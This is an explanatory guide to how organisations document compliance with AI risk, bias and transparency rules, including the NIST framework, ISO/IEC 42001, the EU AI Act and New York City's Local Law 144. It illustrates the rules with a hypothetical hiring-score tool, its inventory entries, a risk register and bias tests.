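# How organisations show that they comply with AI risk, bias and transparency standards

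## What counts as evidence of compliance, and who asks for it

Evidence of AI compliance is the material an organisation produces to show that it meets a rule about artificial intelligence. It might be a register of known risks, the result of a bias test, a certificate or a notice on a website. Some rules are laws that carry fines, while others are voluntary frameworks that organisations adopt because customers expect it or because they need a way to manage what their systems might do. The rules mainly cover managing the risk of harm, testing for bias against groups of people, and telling users and the public how a system works.

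Organisations mostly use established methods to show that they comply with AI standards. "Assurance", now a common name for this work, came from accountancy and later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Other vocabulary comes from product safety, where the usual term is "conformity assessment", which means demonstrating that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements.

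In a hypothetical case, a software vendor builds a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and an employer with offices in New York City and the EU buys it. The employer's recruiters see applicants in order of score and decide whom to interview. They can overrule the tool, but they give the score more weight than anything else in the file. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. They hold different evidence, because the vendor knows what data went into the tool and how its engineers tested it, while only the employer knows which applicants its recruiters interviewed.

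### From requirement to judgement

Suppose the employer's contract obliges the vendor to test every new version of the tool for bias before release. That obligation is a requirement, and the vendor's statement that it does the testing is a claim. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test reports, dates and the name of the person who signed off. Someone then has to make a judgement about whether the evidence is good enough.

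*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the sequence into more steps. An assessor examines the object and gathers evidence, a step called determination. Someone then decides from that evidence whether the object meets the requirement and, if it does, issues a formal statement saying so, called an attestation. Repeat checks, called surveillance, support the attestation over time. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a set of NIST slides, presents the same steps as questions: how should it perform, how do we know it performs, who says so, and what about next week?

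A test report can stop being good evidence of compliance when the software changes. If a vendor retrains its tool in March, the January report describes a version that nobody uses any more.

Evidence of compliance can also fall short because the requirement itself leaves out a relevant risk. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element, so a pot could pass and still shock its owner. New York City's rule on hiring tools has a similar gap. It requires figures by sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can comply in full without learning how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

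Evidence takes four main forms. The easiest to produce is a document that states what should happen, such as a policy, a procedure or instructions for use. One example is the vendor's written rule that no version ships without a bias test. Such a rule shows that someone thought about the issue, but not whether anyone followed the rule.

Records such as release logs, minutes, training registers, incident reports and dated sign-offs show what happened. An assessor can sample them and compare them with each other. A sign-off dated two days after the release it was supposed to permit shows that the release went ahead without it, which a policy could not show.

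Test results concern the system more than the people around it. For the scoring tool, the obvious test compares how often men and women receive high scores. Under the international definition that Carnahan and Phelps use, testing determines a characteristic of an object and includes no attestation. So if a test finds that women receive high scores at 84% of the rate for men, someone still has to decide whether 84% is acceptable. The UK government's guide lists "Is some bias acceptable?" among the questions that a bias audit needs a standard to answer.

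Another kind of evidence is an outsider's opinion, such as an audit report, a certificate or a consultant's review. These opinions mostly rest on the other kinds of evidence, so their worth depends on what the outsider examined. An auditor who read only the vendor's policies cannot vouch for its scores. The outsider also needs an agreed standard to judge against because, as the UK government puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

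### Who does the checking

Assessors call a check by the supplier a first-party check, one by the buyer or user a second-party check, and one by a body independent of both a third-party check. For the scoring tool, the vendor tests its own product, the employer runs some of last year's applications through it before signing, and an outside auditor calculates selection rates. The third party's independence is still limited because, as Merkel notes, it has a financial interest in the assessment, though not in the sale.

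A supplier's own declaration of conformity, a form of self-assessment, is by far the most common practice for products going to market, according to Merkel, who treats it as a claim that needs appropriate evidence. Publication helps because outsiders can then verify or challenge the claim. Merkel also describes levels of increasing confidence. At the lowest level, the supplier tests its own product and signs a declaration. At a higher level, an accredited laboratory, one whose competence another body has assessed, does the testing. At the highest level, an independent body certifies the product, and the supplier's management system is also certified.

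The ladder leaves out one advantage that the employer, as the buyer, has: it can test the tool on its own vacancies. The vendor's figures may come from other companies' vacancies, with different jobs and applicants.

How independent an assessor must be depends on the rule. The rules that accompany New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bar anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute a hiring tool from auditing it. They also bar anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct financial interest in either. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, is much looser. One of its items, as it appears in a comparison table from NIST, calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a colleague from another team would qualify.

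### Controls on paper and controls at work

A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk or secure compliance, such as the vendor's bias test before each release. An assessor needs to find out both whether the control would work if people followed it, which auditors call design effectiveness, and whether people do follow it, which they call operating effectiveness.

The assessor judges the control's design by reading the procedure to find out who runs the test, on what data and for which groups, what result stops a release, and who can override the stop. To judge its operation, the assessor takes the list of all versions released in the past year and asks for the test report on each. If there were twelve releases but only nine reports, the control would be well designed but not working. If all twelve releases had reports but these compared only men with women, the control would be operating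 consistently but would miss the racial bias it is also meant to detect.

A vendor that adopted its procedure last week can show only how the procedure is designed, because it does not yet have records of following it.

Some items in the NIST framework reflect the distinction. One calls for ways of mapping legal risks that are "in place, followed, and documented", and another calls for regular assessment of whether existing controls are effective. Other items are weaker. For example, the fairness item calls for evaluating bias and documenting the results, so an organisation could satisfy it as worded even if the documented results were bad.

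### The main rules

The NIST framework, published in 2023, has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles, training and an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. "Map" covers working out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring. "Manage" covers deciding which risks to treat first and whether the system should go ahead. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, and no regulator enforces it directly.

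ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work and correct its errors. It includes risk assessment, assessment of a system's impact on people, internal audit and review by senior management. An organisation can follow the standard on its own or pay an independent body to certify that it does. The certificate covers the management system, so it does not prove that the scoring tool scores fairly.

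The NIST framework and the ISO standard overlap heavily, and a vendor can often use one risk assessment for both. NIST's comparison table pairs each item of its framework with parts of a final draft of the ISO standard, but the paired items are not equivalent. For example, the table pairs NIST's item on evaluating fairness and bias with ISO guidance on assessing impacts on individuals, groups and society. A vendor could write a thoughtful impact assessment without measuring any selection rates.

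The EU AI Act is binding law that sets duties according to risk, which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from nine banned practices down to uses with minimal or no risk. The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

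The scoring tool falls under Annex III. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance include a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview, and a ranking tool whose recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The Commission classes both as high-risk, so the employer's use of human reviewers does not take the tool out of that category. The vendor is not exempt for being American either. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, and providers and deployers outside the EU whose system's output is used there.

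The provider of a high-risk system must compile a technical file, which describes the system and shows how it meets the Act, and must complete a conformity assessment before sale. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out that assessment itself. If the system follows harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request, the law presumes that it meets the requirements they cover. Deployers also have duties. For instance, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

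National market surveillance authorities do most of the supervising. The Commission's AI Office supervises instead, with some exceptions, where one company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Since the 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can also obtain a provider's or deployer's documents through the market surveillance authority. The reader of a vendor's technical file may therefore be an expert in discrimination law rather than an engineer.

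Local Law 144 is far narrower. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion in New York City, and it has been in effect since January 2023. Before using a tool, the employer must have had an independent auditor audit it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. If the employer's website does not explain what data the tool collects and where the data comes from, candidates can ask in writing, and the employer must answer within 30 days.

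The employer bears the duty, although the vendor may hold most of the data. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules, describes an example in which an employer asks its vendor for an audit and the vendor gives an independent auditor records pooled from several employers.

None of these four rules sets a numerical limit on bias. Carnahan and Phelps compare two standards for water pipes, one that sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and one that sets its material and diameter. For hiring tools, the equivalent of the pressure standard would be a minimum selection rate for every group. Local Law 144 instead requires the employer to calculate and publish how the groups' selection rates compare. An employer with a poor result can still comply, though the law does not stop candidates from suing or the city's human rights commission from acting. Much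 of the evidence an organisation collects under these rules therefore concerns its own conduct, showing that it assessed, tested, recorded and disclosed.

| Rule | Binding or voluntary | Evidence required | Who checks it | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Policies, system inventory, risk assessments, test results | The organisation; customers, if they choose | None from NIST; customers may object |
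| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Records of a working management system, including internal audits and management reviews | The organisation; a certification body, if it wants a certificate | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical file, risk and quality management records, conformity assessment | The provider or, for some systems, a designated outside body; then public authorities | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
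| EU AI Act, transparency | Binding since August 2026 | Notices to users; labels and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Model documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | The AI Office | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
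| New York City Local Law 144 | Binding | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notices to candidates | An independent auditor; the city | Up to $500 for a first violation, then $500 to $1,500 each |

The fines differ less than they appear to in the table. The AI Act's top tier, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, applies only to banned practices, according to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick. In New York, each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe as much as $546,500, not counting any penalty for missing notices.

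### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that were to begin in stages. In 2026 the EU postponed the heaviest of them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption. The Official Journal is the better authority, and it records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements.

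Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025, as has a duty on staff AI literacy. The amendment softened that duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

The AI Act's transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, as did enforcement of all the rules then in application, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission's powers over developers of the most capable models also began that day. Chatbots must now tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated or altered images, video and audio must carry labels and machine-readable marks, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. If the vendor's tool includes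 a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, the Act already covers that chatbot. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Generators of synthetic content that were on the market before August had until the same day to add machine-readable marks.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply later, from 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III, including the scoring tool, and from 2 August 2028 for those in products under Annex I. The vendor can start testing for bias before then, because the amendment lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Lawmakers intended this permission to be available before the high-risk duties begin so that providers could prepare.

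A high-risk system that is already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The vendor could therefore sell its tool in November 2027 and, in principle, avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A vendor and a regulator may well disagree about whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change. A vendor that plans to rely on the exemption needs dated records of when it placed the tool on the market and of every change since.

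## Deciding which AI systems the rules cover, and recording why

An organisation cannot show that it complies with a rule until it knows which of its AI systems the rule covers. It therefore starts with an inventory of every AI system in use. For each system, the organisation names an owner, decides whether it is itself the provider or the deployer, classifies the system under each rule and records its reasons. The reasons matter most when it decides that a rule does not apply, because it will then have no audit or technical file to show.

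### Listing the systems

In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits the state's public bodies, reported that the state had no inventory of the AI its agencies used. The audit examined four agencies, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. One of them, the Department of Motor Vehicles, had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, contrary to what the state's technology office had determined.

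New York State published its first AI inventory on 30 December 2025. It contained 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) identified several that were missing. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools that verify documents and translate forms, but not the facial recognition software it has used since 2010. The state's homeland security department listed Dataminr, a threat monitor, but the State Police use the same product and do not appear in the inventory. Some gaps may be legitimate, since agencies can ask to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons, but the state has not disclosed how many did.

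The definition was part of the problem, because agencies had to report systems that "directly impact the public" and the inventory left out purely internal tools. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told New York Focus that a tool for prioritising grant applications or flagging cases for investigation may seem routine and internal, yet could reasonably count as affecting the public. The children's services agency also did not list the AI software that its subcontractor uses to monitor and train caseworkers. The technology office did not independently check what agencies sent in.

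New York City has similar problems. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's follow-up audit of August 2026 found the city still had no complete inventory, three years after a critical first audit. The follow-up also found that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools, which may be true even though the list is still incomplete. Smart Cities Dive reports that the auditors also found no consensus on what counts as AI.

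An employer can avoid some of this by asking its departments which software scores, ranks, filters or recommends people, rather than whether they use "AI". It can check the answers against invoices and put the same question to its recruitment agencies before applying the legal definitions. New York City's rules, for example, cover only tools in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their relative importance. A scoresheet falls outside that definition if a manager decides that a degree earns ten points and each year of experience earns five, but inside it if software works out the points from past hires. Both belong in the inventory, because the employer may later have to explain why it treated them differently.

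### Naming an owner and deciding the role

A system's owner should be someone who can change how people use it and will hear when something goes wrong. New York's Labor Department uses Eightfold, an AI hiring platform, to match job seekers with vacancies. Eightfold is being sued over its screening practices. When a state senator asked the head of the technology office how the office was managing such risks, he answered that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk". The department had completed a risk assessment, but did not tell New York Focus whether it was taking further precautions because of the lawsuit. An owner's job includes reviewing the system's file after news of such a lawsuit. For the scoring tool, the head of recruitment is a better owner than the IT department, because how recruiters use the tool determines whether New York City's law applies.

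The organisation's role can differ from one system to the next. The employer is the deployer of the tool it bought, but would be the provider of a scoring tool it built and put into service under its own name. A deployer can also become a provider without building anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out three ways this happens.

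An employer that puts its own name or trademark on a vendor's high-risk AI tool may take on the provider's duties, even if it has not changed the code. A contract can allocate those duties differently.

Another is a substantial modification of a high-risk system that stays high-risk. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining the scoring tool on the employer's own hiring records could well qualify, but adjusting a setting that the vendor had already assessed would not. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the vendor planned and documented at the original assessment do not count, so the employer should ask which changes those are before altering the system.

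The last way to become the provider of a high-risk system is to give an existing system a new, high-risk purpose. Suppose the employer's recruiters set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. If the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the employer has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the provider markets the chatbot for almost any task, the draft guidelines treat the chatbot itself as high-risk, even if the terms of service forbid such uses. The employer should keep the sales material as well as the contract, because both help establish the intended purpose.

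The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission was preparing separate guidance on when a deployer becomes a provider.

### New York's test of human judgement

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening candidates. Under the City of New York's rules, any one of three conditions is enough:

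- The employer relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking, and considers nothing else.
- The employer considers other criteria too, but gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached from other factors, including a human decision.

The employer in the example meets the condition on weight, even though its recruiters can overrule the score.

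A small change in procedure could change whether the law applies. If the score counts for 40% of the decision, and work experience and written answers for 30% each, the law applies. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the others to 35% each, the score no longer outweighs either of them. The law could still apply if a recruiter picked a candidate for interview and then dropped her because of a low score.

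An employer that decides it falls outside the law needs evidence of how its recruiters make decisions, as well as a written policy. It could compare candidates' ranking by score with the list of people interviewed for a sample of past vacancies. If recruiters nearly always interviewed the twenty highest scorers, it would be hard to believe that they followed a policy giving the score a weight of 30%.

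Local Law 144 does not require the employer to write this decision down or send it to anyone, which makes compliance very difficult to study from outside. Wright and colleagues attempted such a study in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the city began to apply the law, and reported it in *Null Compliance* (2024). They took a random sample of 391 employers from a list they had compiled, mostly of employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. They trained 155 students to search as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for a bias audit and a notice to candidates. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

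| Employers in the sample | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open in New York City | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that met the researchers' reading of the law.

The share of employers that broke the law may be lower than 95%, because only some of the seven possible reasons Wright and colleagues give for a missing document are breaches. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit done and kept the result to itself. It may have sent its notice by email or post, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Or it may have posted the documents where nobody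 could find them. An outsider cannot tell which reason applies, so the researchers could count the employers that had visibly complied but not those that had failed to. They call this situation "null compliance".

Employers' replies suggest that decisions about scope explain at least some of the silence. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Several had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them from the law.

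There are also signs that some employers hide bad results. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which a ratio is usually treated in the US as a sign of possible discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers might fear that a poor ratio could be used against them in a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues say their figures fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

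The study is early evidence from employers that mostly recruit graduates for professional work. A 30-minute search will also miss some documents, and the letters to employers revealed two more audits. The State Comptroller has since audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

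Wright and colleagues recommend that lawmakers define the scope of such laws by a system's purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the output. They also recommend that employers publish their audits in one shared place.

### The AI Act's exemption

The AI Act comes closer to that recommendation because it classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends. An employer that gives the score little weight might therefore fall outside Local Law 144 while using a tool that is still high-risk in the EU. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that the tool would still be high-risk if used only to choose freelancers, because the Commission's draft guidelines extend the employment category to self-employed and platform workers.

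There is an exemption in Article 6 for systems that belong to a category in Annex III but pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
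- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Under EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. The scoring tool does this, so the vendor cannot claim the exemption by describing the score as preparation for a recruiter's decision. Splitting a product into modest parts also does little to avoid a high-risk classification. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the draft guidelines consider an AI agent as a whole. An agent that sorts CVs, scores them and books interviews is therefore high-risk if those functions together are high-risk, even if the booking function alone would be exempt.

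The provider makes this decision, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, give the document to the authorities on request, and register itself and the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. The EU's data protection bodies objected, and the final amendment of 2026 kept registration in a simplified form, according to Paul, Weiss. The duty to document the assessment also remains.

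Outsiders will therefore be able to see that a provider has claimed the exemption, whereas Local Law 144 gives them no way to see that a New York employer has made the equivalent decision. But the database will not show which private companies use a system, because only public bodies and deployers acting for them must register their use of a high-risk system.

### A completed inventory entry

The fields that the AI Act prescribes for registration make a reasonable starting point for an inventory entry: the provider, the system's name, its intended purpose, the data it uses, how it works, its status and the countries where it is available. Those fields mostly describe the product. The employer also needs to record how its own staff use the tool, who decided which rules apply, and what would make them decide again. A completed entry for the scoring tool might look like this, with invented details:

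| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Applicant scoring tool, version 4.2, bought from the vendor and used under the vendor's name |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Purpose | Scores applications from 0 to 100 to help recruiters choose whom to interview |
| Data used | CVs and answers on the application form |
| Where and since when | New York City and EU offices, since 2 March 2026 |
| Weight in the decision | Recruiters can overrule the score but give it more weight than any other criterion |
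| Role under the AI Act | Deployer; no rebranding, retraining or new purpose |
| AI Act classification | High-risk (hiring, Annex III); no exemption, because the tool profiles applicants. On the EU market before December 2027, so the high-risk duties apply only after a significant design change |
| Local Law 144 | Covered, because the score outweighs every other criterion |
| Voluntary frameworks | Included in the company's NIST risk assessment; no ISO certificate |
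| Evidence kept | Contract, instructions for use, sales brochure, recruiters' guide, check of 200 past applications |
| Decided by | Head of recruitment and employment lawyer, 16 February 2026; confirmed 7 September 2026 |
| Decide again if | The vendor releases a new version, recruiters change the weight of the score, or the company rebrands, retrains or repurposes the tool; otherwise by September 2027 |

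The reasons in the entry are specific enough for someone else to check. In the row for Local Law 144, an auditor could test "score counts for 30%, experience for 35%, written answers for 35%" against the recruiters' records, but would have nothing to test if the row contained only "not applicable".

The vendor could fill in only part of this table. It knows the version and the data, but not how much weight the recruiters give the score or whether someone in the EU office has started using it for promotions. Local Law 144 also requires the employer to publish the date it began using the tool, alongside the audit summary. Several employers may rely on one audit of a shared tool, but each must give the auditor its own past records if it has any. Wright and colleagues found 18 audits but only 13 different reports, because some employers with the same vendor had posted the same one.

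The vendor's technical file also does not show that the employer told its workers about the tool, which the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to do. If the employer uses ethnicity data to check the tool for bias in its EU offices, it must keep its own record of why it strictly needed that data and why anonymised or synthetic data would not have been enough.

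## Managing risk and keeping the records that prove it

Once an organisation knows which rules cover a system, it has to work out how the system could harm people, reduce the risks it finds and keep checking after release. Outsiders see little of this work directly, so they judge it mostly from the organisation's records.

The main frameworks require much the same steps. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) splits that article into tasks and matches them to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. With this mapping and NIST's comparison table, a vendor can keep one set of records for the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework.

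| Step | Record | NIST item | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility | Role chart, appointments | Govern 2.1 | Clause 5.3 | Articles 17, 26 |
| Identify and rate risks | Risk register | Map 5.1 | Clauses 6.1.2, 8.2 | Article 9 |
| Assess effects on people | Impact assessment | Map 1.1 | Clauses 6.1.4, 8.4 | Article 27, for some deployers |
| Choose controls | Treatment plan, statement of applicability | Manage 1.3 | Clauses 6.1.3, 8.3 | Article 9 |
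| Test | Test plan and report | Measure 2.3 | Control on verification and validation | Article 9 |
| Approve release | Dated sign-off | Manage 1.1 | Control on deployment | Article 9 |
| Monitor | Monitoring plan, logs | Measure 2.4 | Clause 9.1 | Articles 12, 26, 72 |
| Record incidents | Incident log, corrective actions | Govern 4.3 | Clause 10.2 | Articles 26, 73 |
| Review | Internal audit reports, minutes | Govern 1.5 | Clauses 9.2, 9.3 | Article 9 |

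For hiring tools, the duties in the last column start in December 2027, but the vendor in the example already works to them because its European customers ask about them. Following the ISO standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), will not by itself give the vendor a presumption of conformity. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European standards body CEN adopted that standard unchanged in March 2026, but the presumption will come from other standards that European committees are still drafting.

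### Naming who is responsible and rating the risk

The ISO standard requires top management to assign responsibility for meeting its requirements and for reporting on how the management system performs. A checker looks for the names of the people responsible and asks whether they can stop a release. Article 26 similarly requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the scoring tool, a checker could ask a recruiter when she was trained and request a recent example of her overruling a score.

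A risk register lists each risk with its cause, owner, rating and response. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how internal auditors often build one by asking product teams "what could go wrong" at each step. Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, but only if the provider can reasonably reduce them through design or technical information. The employer therefore needs its own register for other risks, such as busy recruiters never reading past the twenty highest scores.

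Under the ISO standard, an organisation sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The vendor rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A rating of 12 or more blocks a release, a rating from 6 to 10 needs an executive's approval, and the risk's owner can accept anything lower. In December 2025 one of its engineers noticed that a trial build of version 4.2 marked down applicants with career breaks. The register entry, with invented details, looks like this:

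| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | R-14: the tool gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks |
| Cause | The model learned from past hires, few of whom had gaps in their employment |
| People affected | Parents, especially mothers; carers; people returning after illness |
| Found | 8 December 2025, trial build of version 4.2 |
| Owner | Head of product |
| Rating before controls | Likelihood 4 × severity 4 = 16 (blocks release) |
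| Controls | Remove employment dates from the model's inputs; tell recruiters to read borderline applications with breaks in full |
| Test | Report T-14, 22 January 2026: passed |
| Rating after controls | Likelihood 2 × severity 4 = 8 (needs an executive's approval) |
| Monitoring | Customers compare average scores monthly; limit 3 points |
| Review | At every new version, and at least every six months |

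The severity stays at 4 because the controls make the harm less likely but don't reduce its effect on an applicant who loses an interview. A checker would want to know whether a second person using the vendor's criteria would reach the same ratings. A register in which many risks score 9 or 10, just below the level that blocks a release, deserves a closer look.

### Assessing the effects on people

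A risk assessment can concentrate on harm to the organisation, such as lawsuits or lost customers. *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), by Schellman, a firm that audits companies against the standard, explains that the separate impact assessment considers effects on groups of people and society. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, the impact assessment must cover the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse.

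The two assessments could reach quite different conclusions about career breaks. The vendor might lose a customer or two, while a woman returning to work after three years at home might miss interviews at every employer that uses the tool and never learn why. The impact assessment should therefore include the number of employers that share the tool, although no single employer would think to include it.

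Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The employer in the example, an ordinary private company, does not owe this assessment, but a public hospital that bought the same tool would. The hospital would have to describe:

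- how, how often and for how long it will use the tool
- which groups the tool is likely to affect, and the specific harms they face
- who will oversee the tool, and what the hospital will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer would then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets deployers refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment instead of writing them again. Anyone checking an impact assessment should look for something the organisation changed because of it. If the assessment names "applicants" as the only affected group and led to no changes, it probably wasn't thorough.

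### Choosing controls and testing them

An organisation can accept a risk, avoid it, transfer it to someone else or reduce it. Schellman gives examples from StackAware, an ISO-certified company that relies on OpenAI's models. StackAware accepted the risk that its data might leak to other OpenAI customers, because it was too small to negotiate a separate system. It transferred some of its copyright risk through OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal claims. It reduced the risk of exposing sensitive information by telling staff to opt out of having their data used for training.

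Accepting a risk can be reasonable, but a checker should ask who bears it. If the vendor accepted the career-break risk, applicants would bear most of the harm. Article 9 gives a provider less freedom to accept risks. The provider must first eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A vendor that only warned recruiters about career breaks would have to explain why it could not fix the model.

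The ISO standard also requires a statement of applicability, which lists the controls an organisation needs and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. Annex A offers 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), and an organisation can add its own. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, certification auditors check that the organisation has adopted the necessary controls, justified the omissions and documented the additions. An employer that only buys AI might leave out the control on documenting how a system was designed, because it designs none. That reason would no longer hold if the employer retrained a tool it had bought on its own hiring records.

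StackAware adopted every control in Annex A. An organisation can claim this without much thought, so someone checking the claim learns more by asking for last month's records for a few of the controls.

Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. A checker can compare the date of the test plan with the date of the results. The vendor wrote its plan on 12 January 2026. Its engineers copied 1,000 past applications that had no career break and added an 18-month break to each copy, changing nothing else. A build would pass if the copies lost no more than one point on average and no more than 5% of them lost over three points. The trial build failed, with an average loss of 6.2 points. After the engineers removed employment dates from the model's inputs, the average loss was 0.8 points and 31 copies (3.1%) lost more than three, so the new build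 passed. All the applications came from the vendor's online form, so the test did not cover uploaded CVs.

This test isolates one cause of unfair scores, so it does not replace a bias audit.

### Approving the release

The sign-off should identify the exact version, the evidence the approver considered, the remaining risk and any conditions. The vendor's sign-off might read: "30 January 2026. Version 4.2 approved. R-14 passed test T-14; remaining risk rating of 8 accepted, provided that customers receive monitoring instructions. Chief product officer." A checker compares the version number and date with those in the test report and the release log.

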